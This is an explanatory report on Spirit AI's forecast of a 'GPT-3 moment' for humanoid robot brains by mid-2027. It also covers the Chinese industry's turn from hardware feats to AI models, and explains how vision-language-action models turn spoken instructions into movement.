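# Spirit AI's forecast of a humanoid robot brain breakthrough by mid-2027

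## What did Spirit AI predict, and who said it?

Spirit AI is a Beijing company that builds humanoid robots and the AI software that controls them, which people in the industry call a robot brain. On 17 September 2026, its co-founder and chief scientist, Gao Yang, told Reuters, "We anticipate reaching the GPT-3.0 milestone by mid-2027." GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Gao used the name to mean the point at which a person can tell a robot what to do in ordinary language and the robot makes a reasonable attempt. The remark appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), one of several reprints of the Reuters report.

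Gao also said when and where he expected robots to be put to work. Three of the four dates below are direct quotes. The date for homes is a paraphrase from an earlier version of the same report, Reuters's *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027* (2026).

| Stage | Timing given | What that means in dates | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 milestone: robots attempt what people tell them to do | "by mid-2027" | about nine months after the interview | Gao's |
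| First industrial use | "next one to two years" | up to autumn 2028 | Gao's |
| Simpler tasks in commercial services | "two years from now" | autumn 2028 | Gao's |
| Homes | "at least eight years" | autumn 2034 or later | Reuters's |

The industrial window opens right away and doesn't depend on the milestone, because a factory robot can be useful doing a single well-rehearsed job, without understanding arbitrary requests. The earliest date for homes is more than seven years after the milestone, so on Gao's account a robot brain can reach the GPT-3 milestone and still be far from ready for home use.

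### Robot brains, bodies and training data

Robot brains belong to a wider field called embodied AI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI "integrated with physical systems", including drones and vehicles as well as robots. A robot's brain takes in what the cameras see and what a person has said, and decides how the machine should move. A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body, on legs or on wheels. Han Fengtao, Spirit AI's other co-founder and its chief executive, explained in KrASIA's *This startup thinks large models will finally make robots useful* that "humanoid" describes a shape, while embodied AI is about what the model can do, whatever the machine looks like. A brain of this kind could also run a pair of arms on a workbench.

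The brain is also separate from the body (the motors, joints, hands, sensors and battery) and from the control software that keeps a legged robot from falling over. This control software is already impressive. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026) describes a humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0 that keeps its balance on rugged ground and gets across obstacles. A backflip is demanding for the motors and balance software, but the engineers know in advance which movement they want. A robot told to put the dirty cup in the sink has to find the cups, tell which one is dirty, grip it without knocking over the others, and notice if it slips. Nobody can script all of that beforehand, so the robot needs a brain to handle it. Gao called the brain "the weakest link in the complete robotics stack".

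Han described other weak links in the same interview, which the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr conducted and KrASIA published in English. Han said that dexterous hands, walking on two legs, battery life and the sense of touch all raise materials and engineering problems that AI alone cannot solve. Gao's forecast is about software, so it could come true on schedule while some of these problems remain.

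Robot brains learn from training data, which here means recordings of what a person or robot saw and how the hands or arms then moved. About 1,000 Spirit AI contractors across China wear recording equipment at home or in factories. At the Beijing office, a Reuters reporter watched dozens of young people wearing sensors repeatedly open fridges, unlock safes and cut vegetables. Han compares the training to learning to swim. The model first gets a general idea from large amounts of video, as a beginner might from watching swimmers. It then improves using a smaller quantity of precise recordings made by people steering robots remotely, which play the part of the coach. Data of this sort is scarce, which Reuters gave as the reason use in homes is so far off.

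### Two versions of one interview

Reuters published the interview on 18 September and revised the article within hours. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 carried the earlier version at 09:36 UTC, and BNN Bloomberg carried the later one at 13:14. The two versions share most of their reporting but differ on how far away home use is and on what robots will be able to do in 2027.

In the opening sentence of the earlier version, Reuters reported that deployment in homes "could take at least eight years", attributing the estimate to Spirit AI but not putting it in quotation marks. The wording is slightly odd, since "at least" sets a minimum and "could" softens it. The later version gives no date for homes, only that becoming useful around the house will take "much longer". The only support for this is a sentence of Gao's that appears in both versions, "Entering homes is far harder than both",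 meaning harder than factories and commercial services. It is unclear why Reuters dropped the eight-year figure. Nothing in the later text contradicts it, and it is probably a fair summary, though a reporter's, of something Gao said.

The change to the 2027 forecast matters more. The later version opens with the reporter's paraphrase that humanoids could "complete most general-purpose tasks" on spoken request as early as 2027. Reuters quotes Gao promising only that the robot will "execute a series of reasonable physical actions to attempt the task". A robot that usually went to the table, reached for the right dirty cup and dropped it would fit Gao's description but not the paraphrase, because it would not have completed the task. The headline also exaggerates the claim by turning a GPT-3 milestone into a "ChatGPT-style breakthrough", although it was ChatGPT, not GPT-3, that brought language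 models to a mass public.

Smaller differences in wording also affect what would count as a miss. Between them, the two versions date the breakthrough "as soon as" mid-2027 (an earliest date), "around" then (a best guess) and "by" then (a deadline). A deadline is the fairest reading, because only "by" appears in a direct quotation. It is also not quite clear whose milestone this is. Gao said "we", which could mean his company or his field. The earlier version refers to an industry breakthrough, and International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026) also attributes the milestone to the robotics industry.

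The best-supported reading of the forecast is the modest claim that by mid-2027 at least one robot brain, quite possibly Spirit AI's, will make a sensible attempt at a wide range of spoken requests. In the quoted remarks, Gao doesn't give a success rate for those attempts or specify how wide the range has to be.

### The people behind the forecast

Reuters called Gao the "founder" of Spirit AI in its first headline and the company's "head" in the opening sentence of the later version. Both descriptions are imprecise, because Gao is one of two founders and is not the chief executive. An investor briefing from Spirit AI (2025) lists Han as chief executive, with more than ten years of experience in robot hardware, and Gao as chief technology officer, with similar experience in robot AI. By the time of the interview, Gao was chief scientist. The forecast therefore comes from the founder who specializes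 in the models, which is a reason to take seriously what he says about research progress. He has less of an advantage over other informed people in predicting when factories and hotels will buy robots.

Gao earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In KrASIA's *Entrepreneurship is like "playing a game," says Spirit AI co-founder Gao Yang*, he recalled that he had not believed in what OpenAI was doing until the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He then decided that robots were the next logical step. That history probably explains why he measures robots against GPT models, and it may also incline him to expect robotics to follow the same course.

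Han had been chief technology officer of Rokae, a Chinese maker of industrial robots, where he oversaw the mass production of tens of thousands of machines. In June 2023, while still at Rokae, he published a 10,000-word essay arguing that robots sold poorly because they lacked intelligence, which made them hard to use, and that large AI models could supply that intelligence. He left some months later to start Spirit AI with Gao. In 2025, Han estimated that about 80% of the company's effort went into the model and 20% into hardware.

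Gao dates the start of the company to late 2023. Reuters gives 2024, and Caixin's *China's Spirit AI Valued at Over 10 Billion Yuan* (2026) narrows that to January. It has grown quickly since. Spirit AI had nearly 60 employees when Han gave his interview in 2025 and about 300 by September 2026, without counting the contractors who record data. Its valuation has risen even faster:

- about $450 million in May 2025, according to the company's own briefing
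- more than 10 billion yuan (roughly $1.4 billion) in February 2026, when Caixin reported that it had raised nearly 2 billion yuan in two rounds
- 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) in September 2026, by which time it had raised over $670 million in all, according to Reuters

Gao declined to tell Reuters whether the company planned to sell shares to the public.

Spirit AI's investors include Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the Chinese technology companies Huawei and Xiaomi. Two other investors, the battery maker CATL and the online retailer JD.com, also use the robots in their operations. Reuters mentioned both roles for JD.com but not for CATL, which Spirit AI names as an investor in its briefing. Working with its investors gives a young robotics company real production lines to learn on. But these deployments are weaker evidence of demand than sales to unrelated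 buyers would be, because a shareholder has reasons to take a robot that an ordinary buyer lacks.

The robot is the Moz1, which Spirit AI launched in June 2025. It has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, so it doesn't need to walk. This fits Han's view that useful work is mostly done with the arms and hands. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that it has 26 degrees of freedom, meaning its joints can move in 26 independent ways. It also reports that the joints are force-controlled, which means they regulate how hard they push as well as where they go. Force control matters for any job in which the robot touches things that bend, resist or break.

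Reports differ on how many of the robots are at work. Reuters reported "tens" of Moz1 robots on production lines at CATL and JD.com. Han had spoken to Bloomberg a few weeks earlier, and AInauten's *China's Spirit AI bets on smarter robot brains*, a short summary of the Bloomberg article, puts the number deployed in China at several hundred. Both can be right if the larger figure includes other customers and other kinds of work, such as the office errands Han described. At CATL, a Spirit AI robot has carried out final tests on battery packs since December 2025, according to Caixin. "Production lines" is an odd description for JD.com, a retailer, where Internet Info Agency found the robots in shops, demonstrating and explaining products to customers.

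Spirit AI has since built a second robot, the Moz2, for the next stage of Gao's timetable. Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026), a report from China's main AI trade show in July, describes it as a robot for supermarkets, hotels and office buildings, with 32 degrees of freedom and three-fingered hands. Spirit AI plans to test first how people get on with the robot in these places. It will stock shelves and deliver to hotel rooms later, as the company transfers skills from the Moz1.

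## Why did Chinese humanoid firms turn from hardware feats to robot brains in 2026?

Spirit AI's robots roll on wheels and do fairly dull jobs. Other companies make the best-known Chinese humanoids, which compete in sports and entertain audiences. By August 2026, the fastest of them could outrun any human. That year, their makers began spending much more on robot brains, because so many firms could build an agile body that agility no longer set a robot apart, and most customers still had little use for a robot that could only run and dance.

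### What the bodies could do

In April 2026 a humanoid called Lightning ran the Beijing E-Town half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). A year earlier the winning robot took two hours and 40 minutes. Lightning's maker, the phone company Honor, cooled the robot's motors with a liquid system adapted from smartphones, as Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) explains.

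The World Humanoid Robot Games followed in Beijing from 22 to 26 August. Gizmodo (2026) counted 2,056 robots from 666 teams, about four times as many robots as in 2025. On the opening day, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's 9.58. By the last day, the same model had run it in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). The 2025 winner had taken more than 20 seconds. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics makes both Tiangong Ultra and the Tien Kung 3.0 (Tien Kung is another spelling of Tiangong). Other robots boxed and played football, and McCambridge (2026), in *Robots impress at China's World Humanoid Robot Games*, mentions backflips and cartwheels.

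### Why sprinting is easier than laundry

Engineers often teach a robot to run by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards the software for controlling the body well. Most of the practice can happen in a physics simulation, where a virtual robot can fall repeatedly without damage. Running suits this method because distance and speed are easy to score and a flat track is easy to simulate. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who has spent most of his career training two-legged robots, told Scientific American that the half-marathon involved no scientific advance in walking. He attributed the faster times to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment".

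A running robot also needs to understand very little of its surroundings. The half-marathon robots followed a dedicated course that their teams had rehearsed, with support crews behind them, and people steered 62% of the entries remotely. Fern compared the autonomous ones to a car that can stay in its lane. But a towel lands in a different shape every time someone drops it, so nobody can script the folding in advance. Fetching a dirty cup can't be scripted either, and stronger legs don't help with either task.

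Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum, thinks audiences confuse performance with competence. We can safely assume that a person who runs a fast half-marathon can also cross a crowded room without hurting anyone, but we can't assume the same of a robot. During its record run, Lightning crashed into a barricade, fell, and stayed down until its handlers stood it up.

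Robots that win races also have specialized bodies. Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan pointed out that the fastest robots have huge hip and knee motors and small arms, just big enough for balance. Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the Games, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026). A robot for housework or assembly needs good arms and hands above all.

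The organizers of the Games did try to test useful skills. Twenty-one of the 51 events simulated work in places such as factories, hotels and homes. Eight of these tested dexterity by having robots open lids, connect cables and pick up beans with tweezers. Robots had to run, dance and play table tennis autonomously, but in the work events a team could generally steer its robot by remote control and still get half credit. Without a record of who was steering, a medal in a work event is therefore weak evidence of a capable brain.

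In an interview for Yan Zhuang's New York Times article *A Chinese Robot Beat Usain Bolt’s 100-Meter Record. Should We Be Impressed?*, Fern said he was more impressed by a robot that played tennis against a person, since it had to track the ball, decide where to go and time its stroke. But tennis involves only one ball and one aim, and a robot in a kitchen would have to handle much more.

### Where the money went

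Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to the research firm ITjuzi, cited in The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). Gasgoo's *44 Billion Yuan Floods into Embodied AI* (2026) gives a much lower total of nearly 43.8 billion yuan up to 12 June, with over half going to work on robot brains. The earlier cut-off can't plausibly explain the gap, because investors would have had to spend about ten times faster in the last 18 days of June than before. The two counts probably include different companies or kinds of deal.

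On the lower count, investors put roughly 22 billion yuan into robot brains in less than six months. Without a comparable share for 2025, this doesn't prove that they had moved away from bodies. The robot makers' own actions are better evidence.

Unitree is the clearest example of this turn. It is the world's largest producer of robot dogs and became famous for humanoids that dance and perform kung fu on Chinese television. China Daily's *One giant leap for humanoid kind* (2026) reports that Unitree listed on the Shanghai stock exchange on 19 August and closed the day up 460%. The next day its founder, Wang Xingxing, said the company was putting more money and staff into world models than into anything else. A world model predicts how a scene will change, ideally as a result of a given action, so that a robot can anticipate what will happen if it pulls a drawer or tips a cup. According to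 CTech's *We are marching towards a ChatGPT moment*, Wang admitted that Unitree was "lagging behind" in applying AI models to real-world settings and called these models the industry's biggest bottleneck.

Unitree's third-quarter accounts, published in late October, support his claim. Research and development spending rose 250%, mainly to support embodied AI, and net profit fell 17%, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%* (2026). 金融界's *财报“不好看”，宇树科技股价下跌！王兴兴说* (2026) reports that revenue still grew 70%, to 665 million yuan, and that selling costs also rose sharply. Part of the fall in profit therefore came from Unitree's spending to catch up on robot brains, even as its sales of robot bodies grew quickly.

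Several others made similar moves in 2026:

- **Agibot**, a large humanoid maker in Shanghai, released a world model that generates video of a robot handling objects. Its co-founder Yao Maoqing said that robot companies without their own large AI model had no future, according to Xinhua's *中 체화지능, '몸체' 경쟁에서 '두뇌' 경쟁으로 전환 가속...상용화 과제는?* (2026), an overview from the end of November.
- **The Beijing humanoid centre** unveiled a brain called Pelican-Unify in the week of its sprint records.
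- **Robbyant**, a subsidiary of the payments company Ant Group, took outside investment for the first time in August and planned to close a second round by the end of the year.
- **X Square Robot** announced a valuation above 20 billion yuan on 29 June. Gasgoo's *Who Was First?* (2026) describes how a neighbouring rival, AI² Robotics, announced the same thing on the same day and both claimed to be first.
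- **Xiaomi**, an investor in Spirit AI, has a competing model called Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

As part of the same rush, Spirit AI raised 1.5 billion yuan in June, its fourth round in three months, according to The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking*. In November a smaller company, RoboScience, raised several hundred million yuan, which it plans to spend on improving its AI model.

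Seer Robotics, the stock market's first "robot brain" company, is a less convincing example. Gasgoo's *XiaoZhi Weekly News* (2026) reports that Seer listed in Hong Kong on 24 June and raised HK$1.067 billion, and that its shares rose more than 30% at the open. But its main product is an industrial controller that directs a robot's movements, not a model that can interpret an unfamiliar request. Seer was selling these controllers well before the present boom, and robots in more than 1,000 factories use them. Still, the listing suggests that by June the words "robot brain" appealed to investors.

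### Why the shift came in 2026

The first cause is that robot bodies became cheaper and more alike. As competition pushed prices down, robot makers decided that "the margin won't come from the hardware but from the brain", in the words of Dermot McGrath, a Shanghai technology consultant quoted in The Business Times. The races support his view. More than 100 teams entered the 2026 half-marathon, up from about 20 the year before. At the Games, a phone maker's robot finished the 100 metres within a tenth of a second of the Beijing centre's winning time of 9.39 seconds. Jonathan Hurst, who worked with Fern on an early running robot, said teams around the world were now reproducing the method at a fraction of the cost.

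Exports have become harder too. In July the US Federal Communications Commission banned, on national security grounds, future imports of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. The ban closes off a large market to Chinese firms just when many of them have similar machines to sell.

Customers were also asking what the robots were for. Unitree's share prospectus shows that it sells mostly to universities and research institutions, which study and program the humanoids. That market can support a good business but probably not a mass one. Factories and shops want a machine that does a job for less than the alternative, and Yu Chao, chief executive of Lumos Robotics, said in SBS's *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) that "simply running and jumping does not improve efficiency." Xiong Youjun, who runs the Beijing humanoid centre, conceded in August that humanoids still give a worse return on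 investment than industrial robots or human workers, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Pékin remporte les Humanoid Games* (2026).

Sales figures can hide this problem. A Chinese industry body reported that the country's firms delivered more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems* (Li, 2026) cites a lower count from the research firm IDC, which found fewer than 25,000 worldwide and a Chinese share of 77.9%, or about 19,000. The two organizations may define a humanoid or a delivery differently. Xinhua warns that robots that have been shipped are not necessarily being put to work.

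Some firms now advertise their robots' endurance at ordinary jobs instead of acrobatics. In November, seven AI² Robotics machines served drinks to journalists at the APEC summit in Shenzhen for seven days in a row, according to Xinhua's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026). A week of steady service is closer than a sprint to what a hotel would pay for, though serving drinks in a media centre is still a public display and a fairly easy job.

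Investors added to the pressure by paying for much more than Unitree's existing business. The company's shares peaked at 1,100 yuan, which valued it at 444.9 billion yuan. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics Shares Fall 10%* (2026) reports that the value dropped to about 240 billion within days of the listing. At the end of October it stood at 267.9 billion, still about 147 times the revenue of the previous nine months. Sales of dancing robots to universities cannot justify that price, so shareholders must be expecting humanoids to do useful work in very large numbers, which Unitree cannot achieve without a robot brain.

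Private investors have the same expectation and can move their money to whichever company seems closest to meeting it. Some people in the industry expect only three to five developers of these models to end up dominating, according to Xinhua. If they are right, a robot maker that waits may have to buy its robots' brains from a competitor, which helps explain why so many companies are developing their own at the same time.

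### What the government did

Chinese policy promoted robot brains well before 2026. In November 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published guidance on humanoid robots that put a "brain" based on large AI models first among the technologies to develop. Hannas and colleagues trace how the idea then spread through national and local plans. In February 2025, the city of Beijing planned to deploy about 10,000 embodied AI robots by 2027 and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan, with a large brain model among its goals. In March, the premier's annual work report named embodied intelligence for the first time, and Shanghai published its own plan in August. In October, the Communist Party's Central Committee listed embodied intelligence among the technologies whose development China should accelerate.

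UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, places embodied intelligence within China's national Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. It also describes how local governments fund sites where robots can train and companies can test them. Beijing and Shenzhen have state-backed "data factories" that record robots at work, according to The Star. These recordings are expensive to make and useful to many companies, so a public site can spare each start-up from building its own. It is less clear how much of the data is good.

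The ministry's guidance came out in 2023, so policy alone cannot explain why companies changed course in 2026, though it made the change easier once they were ready. The AI also had to improve. Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing* (May 2025) described how progress at Chinese AI firms such as DeepSeek was allowing robot makers to pair impressive hardware with useful software. The turn to robot brains was therefore already under way in 2025, and in 2026 it came to dominate investment and company strategy.

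### Why bodies still matter

Not everyone agrees that the brain is the only thing holding humanoids back. At the end of the 100-metre final, several robots hit the padded barrier and some sparked. Staff put out the fires and carried nearly all the runners away on stretchers. A robot can break down after a nine-second race and still have done its job, but a factory robot has to last for thousands of hours. Xu Qiaosheng, a robotics investor who watched the Games, noted that such events strain batteries and cooling.

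Ding, by contrast, thinks the half-marathon showed that hardware is no longer the limit, so engineers can now concentrate on the algorithms. This is persuasive for legs and motors, which a long run tests, but much less so for hands. To grip an egg, a hand needs sensors that measure pressure, and the force signal has to reach the motors within milliseconds or the robot may drop or crush the egg. Han Fengtao also includes hands and touch in his list of unsolved problems at Spirit AI.

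Investors seem to agree, since makers of touch sensors, dexterous hands and joint modules also kept attracting capital in 2026, according to Li. In October the sensor company Hesai launched a camera system that turns real places into detailed 3D scenes for training robots. Like the brain companies, its chief executive, Li Yifan, said that "a robot that can dance does not necessarily have value", and he also described hardware as the robot's "eyes" and "muscles". He and Gao Yang each describe a bottleneck that their own company sells a remedy for. Fern, who has no obvious product to promote here, thinks humanoids lack general-purpose intelligence and also reliability, which depends on the body as well as the brain.

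Some firms still compete on bodies. Days before the Games, Unitree showed a humanoid called "Superman" with a claimed top speed of 12.66 metres per second, faster than Bolt's peak. EngineAI, in Shenzhen, runs a fighting league for humanoids and is best known for the T800, which once kicked over the company's founder, Zhao Tongyang. Yet even Zhao describes the AI brain as the robot's "soul", according to 羊城晚报's *Giving humanoid robots an "AI brain" is key to future innovation* (2026). The Beijing centre launched a cheap, 39-kilogram body for mass production in the same week as its new model. Fast robots remain good advertising, and these companies now compete on brains as well as bodies.

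The two kinds of work are also hard to separate. Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the robotics firm Ace Robotics, argued in July that companies have to design a robot's hardware together with the way they collect its training data. He reasoned that developers now gather much of this data from people demonstrating tasks, so if the robot's hand differs too much from a human one, or has no sense of touch, the brain will learn movements that its body can't reproduce (Chen, 2026, *China's robot firms' lament*).

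## How does a robot brain turn a spoken instruction into movement?

Spirit AI's robot brain is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. It generates only a second or two of movement at a time. The robot carries out some or all of that movement, and the model then uses new camera images to generate the next stretch. In January 2026 Spirit AI released the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) of one such model, Spirit v1.5, and the code for running it, so its design is public.

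### From a sentence to two seconds of movement

When a person says "put the cup in the sink", speech recognition software first has to turn the sentence into text, because Spirit v1.5 accepts text, not sound, according to Spirit AI's *Spirit-v1.5* (2026). The model receives this text along with its current observations, which in a typical VLA are camera images, often including close-ups from the wrists, and the robot's current joint angles.

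The text and images go into a vision-language model, which its developers have already trained on huge numbers of pictures and captions. Spirit AI's *Spirit-v1.5 (Base)* identifies this model as Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This earlier training lets the robot brain connect the word "cup" with many kinds of cup that no robot in its training data ever touched.

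*π0.5*, a study of a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, tested how much this kind of general knowledge helps. The researchers left web images and text out of the robot training, although the underlying vision-language model had already learned from the web. The robot became worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object by name, but it tidied mock homes about as well as before, probably because those tasks depended less on unusual vocabulary.

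A second component, called a diffusion transformer, then generates an action chunk, which is a short run of target positions for the joints and grippers. Spirit AI's code uses 60 positions by default. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different VLA, trained partly on recordings from Spirit AI's Moz1 robot. The paper represents each position of the Moz1 with 16 numbers, covering seven joints in each arm and one gripper per hand, at 30 positions a second. At that size and rate, 60 positions would consist of 960 numbers and last two seconds.

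Ordinary control software drives the motors towards each target in turn. Physical Intelligence's model sends 50 targets a second to simple controllers, which push a joint harder the further it is from its target and damp its motion. Black and colleagues used no separate software to plan a path or detect collisions, so if the model generated a movement through a wine glass, nothing later in the system would steer the arm around it.

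After the robot completes part or all of the run, the cameras supply new images and the cycle starts again. If the cup has slid, the next run can aim for its new position. A longer run means fewer interruptions but slower reactions, because the robot doesn't use new images to correct its movement until the next calculation.

Joining the runs smoothly is difficult. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) explains the problem for a VLA with the same vision-language model and the same type of action component as Spirit v1.5. That VLA takes 80 milliseconds to generate a run on a consumer graphics card. The robot will stop and start if it waits for each run, but if it keeps moving, the new run may begin at a slightly different position from the arm's, which makes the arm jerk.

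Xiaomi's engineers therefore feed the movements the robot is about to make into the next calculation, so that the new run continues from them. But successive movements tend to be similar, so the model could predict fairly well by continuing the previous run, without using the images or the instruction. The engineers fixed this by letting only the first part of each new run draw on the earlier movements, so the model has to base the rest on what the cameras show.

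### Learning by imitation

Developers train VLAs mainly by imitation learning. They give the network one moment from a recording of a person doing a task, often by steering a robot remotely, and adjust the weights so that it predicts what the person did next. Black and colleagues express the aim as making the recorded actions as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing this loss, the number that measures how wrong the model is:

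L = −log p(a | o, l)

*a* is the recorded run of actions, *o* is the observation, *l* is the instruction, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that run. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the person's actual movement. It measures how closely the model matches the recording, not whether the robot completes the task. A movement one centimetre away from the person's may be harmless or knock the cup onto the floor, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

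The simplest kind of model predicts one movement, and training penalizes the squared distance between the predicted movement and the recorded one. This goes wrong when there are several good ways to do a task. Say a bowl stands between the gripper and the cup. Half the people in the recordings reached 10 centimetres to the left of the bowl, and half reached 10 centimetres to the right. If the model predicts an offset of *x* centimetres, its average squared error is *x*² + 100, which is lowest when *x* is zero, so the gripper would go straight into the bowl.

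Some developers penalize the plain distance instead of its square, as in *StarVLA QwenOFT Qwen3-VL-4B for RoboDojo (100k)*. If most people went left, the best prediction then becomes the left-hand route. But with an even split, every offset from 10 centimetres left to 10 centimetres right has the same average error, so training doesn't steer the model away from the bowl. This method is still reasonable for tasks that nearly everyone does the same way.

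### Refining random numbers into a movement

Diffusion and flow matching avoid the problem by generating one complete movement instead of predicting an average. Both start from random numbers and refine them in steps. Diffusion, also common in image generators, gradually removes the randomness, or noise. In flow matching, a closely related method, the network learns the direction that leads from noise to a realistic movement. Physical Intelligence and Xiaomi use flow matching.

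To create a training example, the software takes a recorded movement *a* and some random noise *ε*, and blends them in a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives the blend *x*, the proportion, the observation and the instruction. It then has to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, which is *a* − *ε*. If *v* stands for its prediction, the loss is:

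L = ‖v(x, τ, o, l) − (a − ε)‖²

For example, if the recorded offset for one number is 10 and the noise is −2, the correct direction is 12, and five equal steps of 2.4 lead from −2 to 10. A running robot has no recording, so the software starts from fresh noise and follows the network's predicted direction, which can change at each step. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* takes five steps and Physical Intelligence's model takes ten. Each step adjusts all the numbers in the run together.

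Flow matching also uses a squared error, but it avoids the averaging problem because the network's input includes the partly refined movement. At the start, that movement is pure noise, and the best prediction points between the two routes around the bowl. Once the movement leans left, nearly all the recordings that could have produced it went left, so the network is mostly averaging left-hand routes. Different starting noise can lead to the right-hand route, which is just as good.

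Flow matching is one of several solutions. In the first stage of its training, Xiaomi's model predicts several candidate movements and a score for each, and the training corrects only the candidate closest to the recording, so one candidate can specialize in going left and another in going right. Physical Intelligence begins by converting movements into tokens, which its model predicts one after another, as a language model predicts pieces of words. This makes training fast but control slow, so the company later adds a small flow-matching component to generate the movements.

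### How small errors grow

A robot that learns by imitation is most reliable in situations like those in its recordings, but its own mistakes put it in unfamiliar ones. Suppose the gripper closes slightly too far to one side and tips the cup. Careful demonstrators rarely tip cups, so the model has few examples of what to do next. Its next movement is likely to be worse, which makes the scene even less familiar.

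A robot's ability to recover from slips matters more as tasks get longer. If a robot makes 100 small movements, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a slip at each, and recovers immediately, it makes 0.1 faulty movements per task on average. If the first slip makes every later movement faulty too, the average is about 4.9. Doubling the length of the task raises the average to 0.2 with immediate recovery, but nearly quadruples it to 18.8 without recovery. Real robots fall somewhere between these extremes, and training can move them towards immediate recovery.

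One remedy is to record people recovering from mistakes. According to Spirit AI's *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026), the people who recorded most of the data for v1.5 had a goal but no script, so the recordings include recoveries and transitions between actions. If someone tips a cup and sets it upright, the model gets an example to imitate the next time a cup tips.

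Physical Intelligence was more selective in its final training stage and kept only successful recordings below a certain length. The two approaches are compatible because a successful recording can include a quick recovery, and the length limit probably removes those in which the person fumbled for a long time.

Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, is another remedy. The robot attempts the task itself, so the training covers the situations that its own errors create. The reward can depend on whether the cup ends up in the sink. *SA-VLA* applies this method to a VLA that already uses flow matching. It gives rewards at each step, not only at the end, and has the robot explore alternatives.

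*SA-VLA* is meant for benchmarks that run in simulation. In a real kitchen, a failed attempt can break a cup, somebody has to put everything back, and the software needs a reliable way to tell whether the attempt succeeded. It therefore makes sense to train the robot by imitation first, then use reinforcement learning to improve it once it is fairly competent.

### Spirit v1.6 and memory for long jobs

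A robot that rarely fails at a single step will still often fail at a long job. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, ten in a row succeed only about 60% of the time. Long jobs also require memory. Spirit AI describes v1.5 as working from the current observations and the text of the instruction. Once a robot has put a bowl into a dishwasher and closed the door, the camera images no longer show whether it has done that step.

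In July 2026, Spirit AI presented v1.6 as a solution to this "goldfish memory", according to *千寻智能最强大脑亮相WAIC* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. At a trade show in Shanghai, a staff member told a Moz1 to tidy a mock living room. The robot put a cola in the fridge and a dirty bowl in the dishwasher. As it was about to move on to some soft toys by the sofa, a ball of paper landed on the table. The robot stopped, threw the paper away, and went back to the toys without restarting the whole job.

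Spirit AI furnished the room and chose the task, so the demonstration shows that v1.6 can do this but not how often it would succeed. Still, resuming an interrupted job is a better test of memory than completing a fixed sequence, which a script could do if every object were in the expected place.

Spirit v1.6 combines a VLA with a world model, which estimates how each action will change the scene. During pretraining (the first, broad stage of training), v1.6 also learns to predict abstract action tokens, each standing for a larger piece of behaviour than a single joint position, so long tasks require less calculation.

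A robot needs a memory as well as a world model, according to 机器之心. The world model can predict that the cola will end up in the fridge if the robot lets go of it there, but the robot also has to remember what it has already put away. For a long job, the system has to keep track of the original goal, which parts are finished, where the objects are, and anything that has gone wrong. 机器之心's article explains what this memory must contain but not how Spirit AI built it.

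*MemoryVLA* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible method, which is to give a VLA a store of past visual details and more abstract information about what was happening. The model can consult this store when it generates the next movement.

The robot also has to check its own work. It can finish a grasping movement without having the can in its gripper, so v1.6 is supposed to look again and then continue, retry or change the plan. Developers care so much about noticing failures because retries can make a long job much more likely to succeed. If a robot noticed every failure in the ten-step job and could retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, its overall success rate would rise from about 60% to 97.5%. That is optimistic, since some failures are hard to see and others, such as a smashed bowl, don't allow a second attempt.

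Spirit AI released a newer open model, v1.8, in December 2026. 新浪科技's *刚刚，具身Scaling Law被改写！500小时跑赢5000小时* (2026) attributes the model's gains mainly to the quality, variety and mixture of its training data.

### One model, or a planner and a controller?

Many earlier systems divided the work between two models. A planner, usually a large language or vision-language model, broke the request into steps such as "pick up the cup", and a separate controller turned each step into movement. Older robots often used one program to identify objects, another to plan and a third to move the arm.

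Spirit AI prefers a single model trained end to end. Han Fengtao told China Daily (2026) that this reduces the errors associated with modular designs. The company also argues that less information is lost between perception and movement. For example, if a perception module passes on only a cup's position, the controller can't take into account that the cup is full or that its handle is wet. A single network can in principle use any detail in the image.

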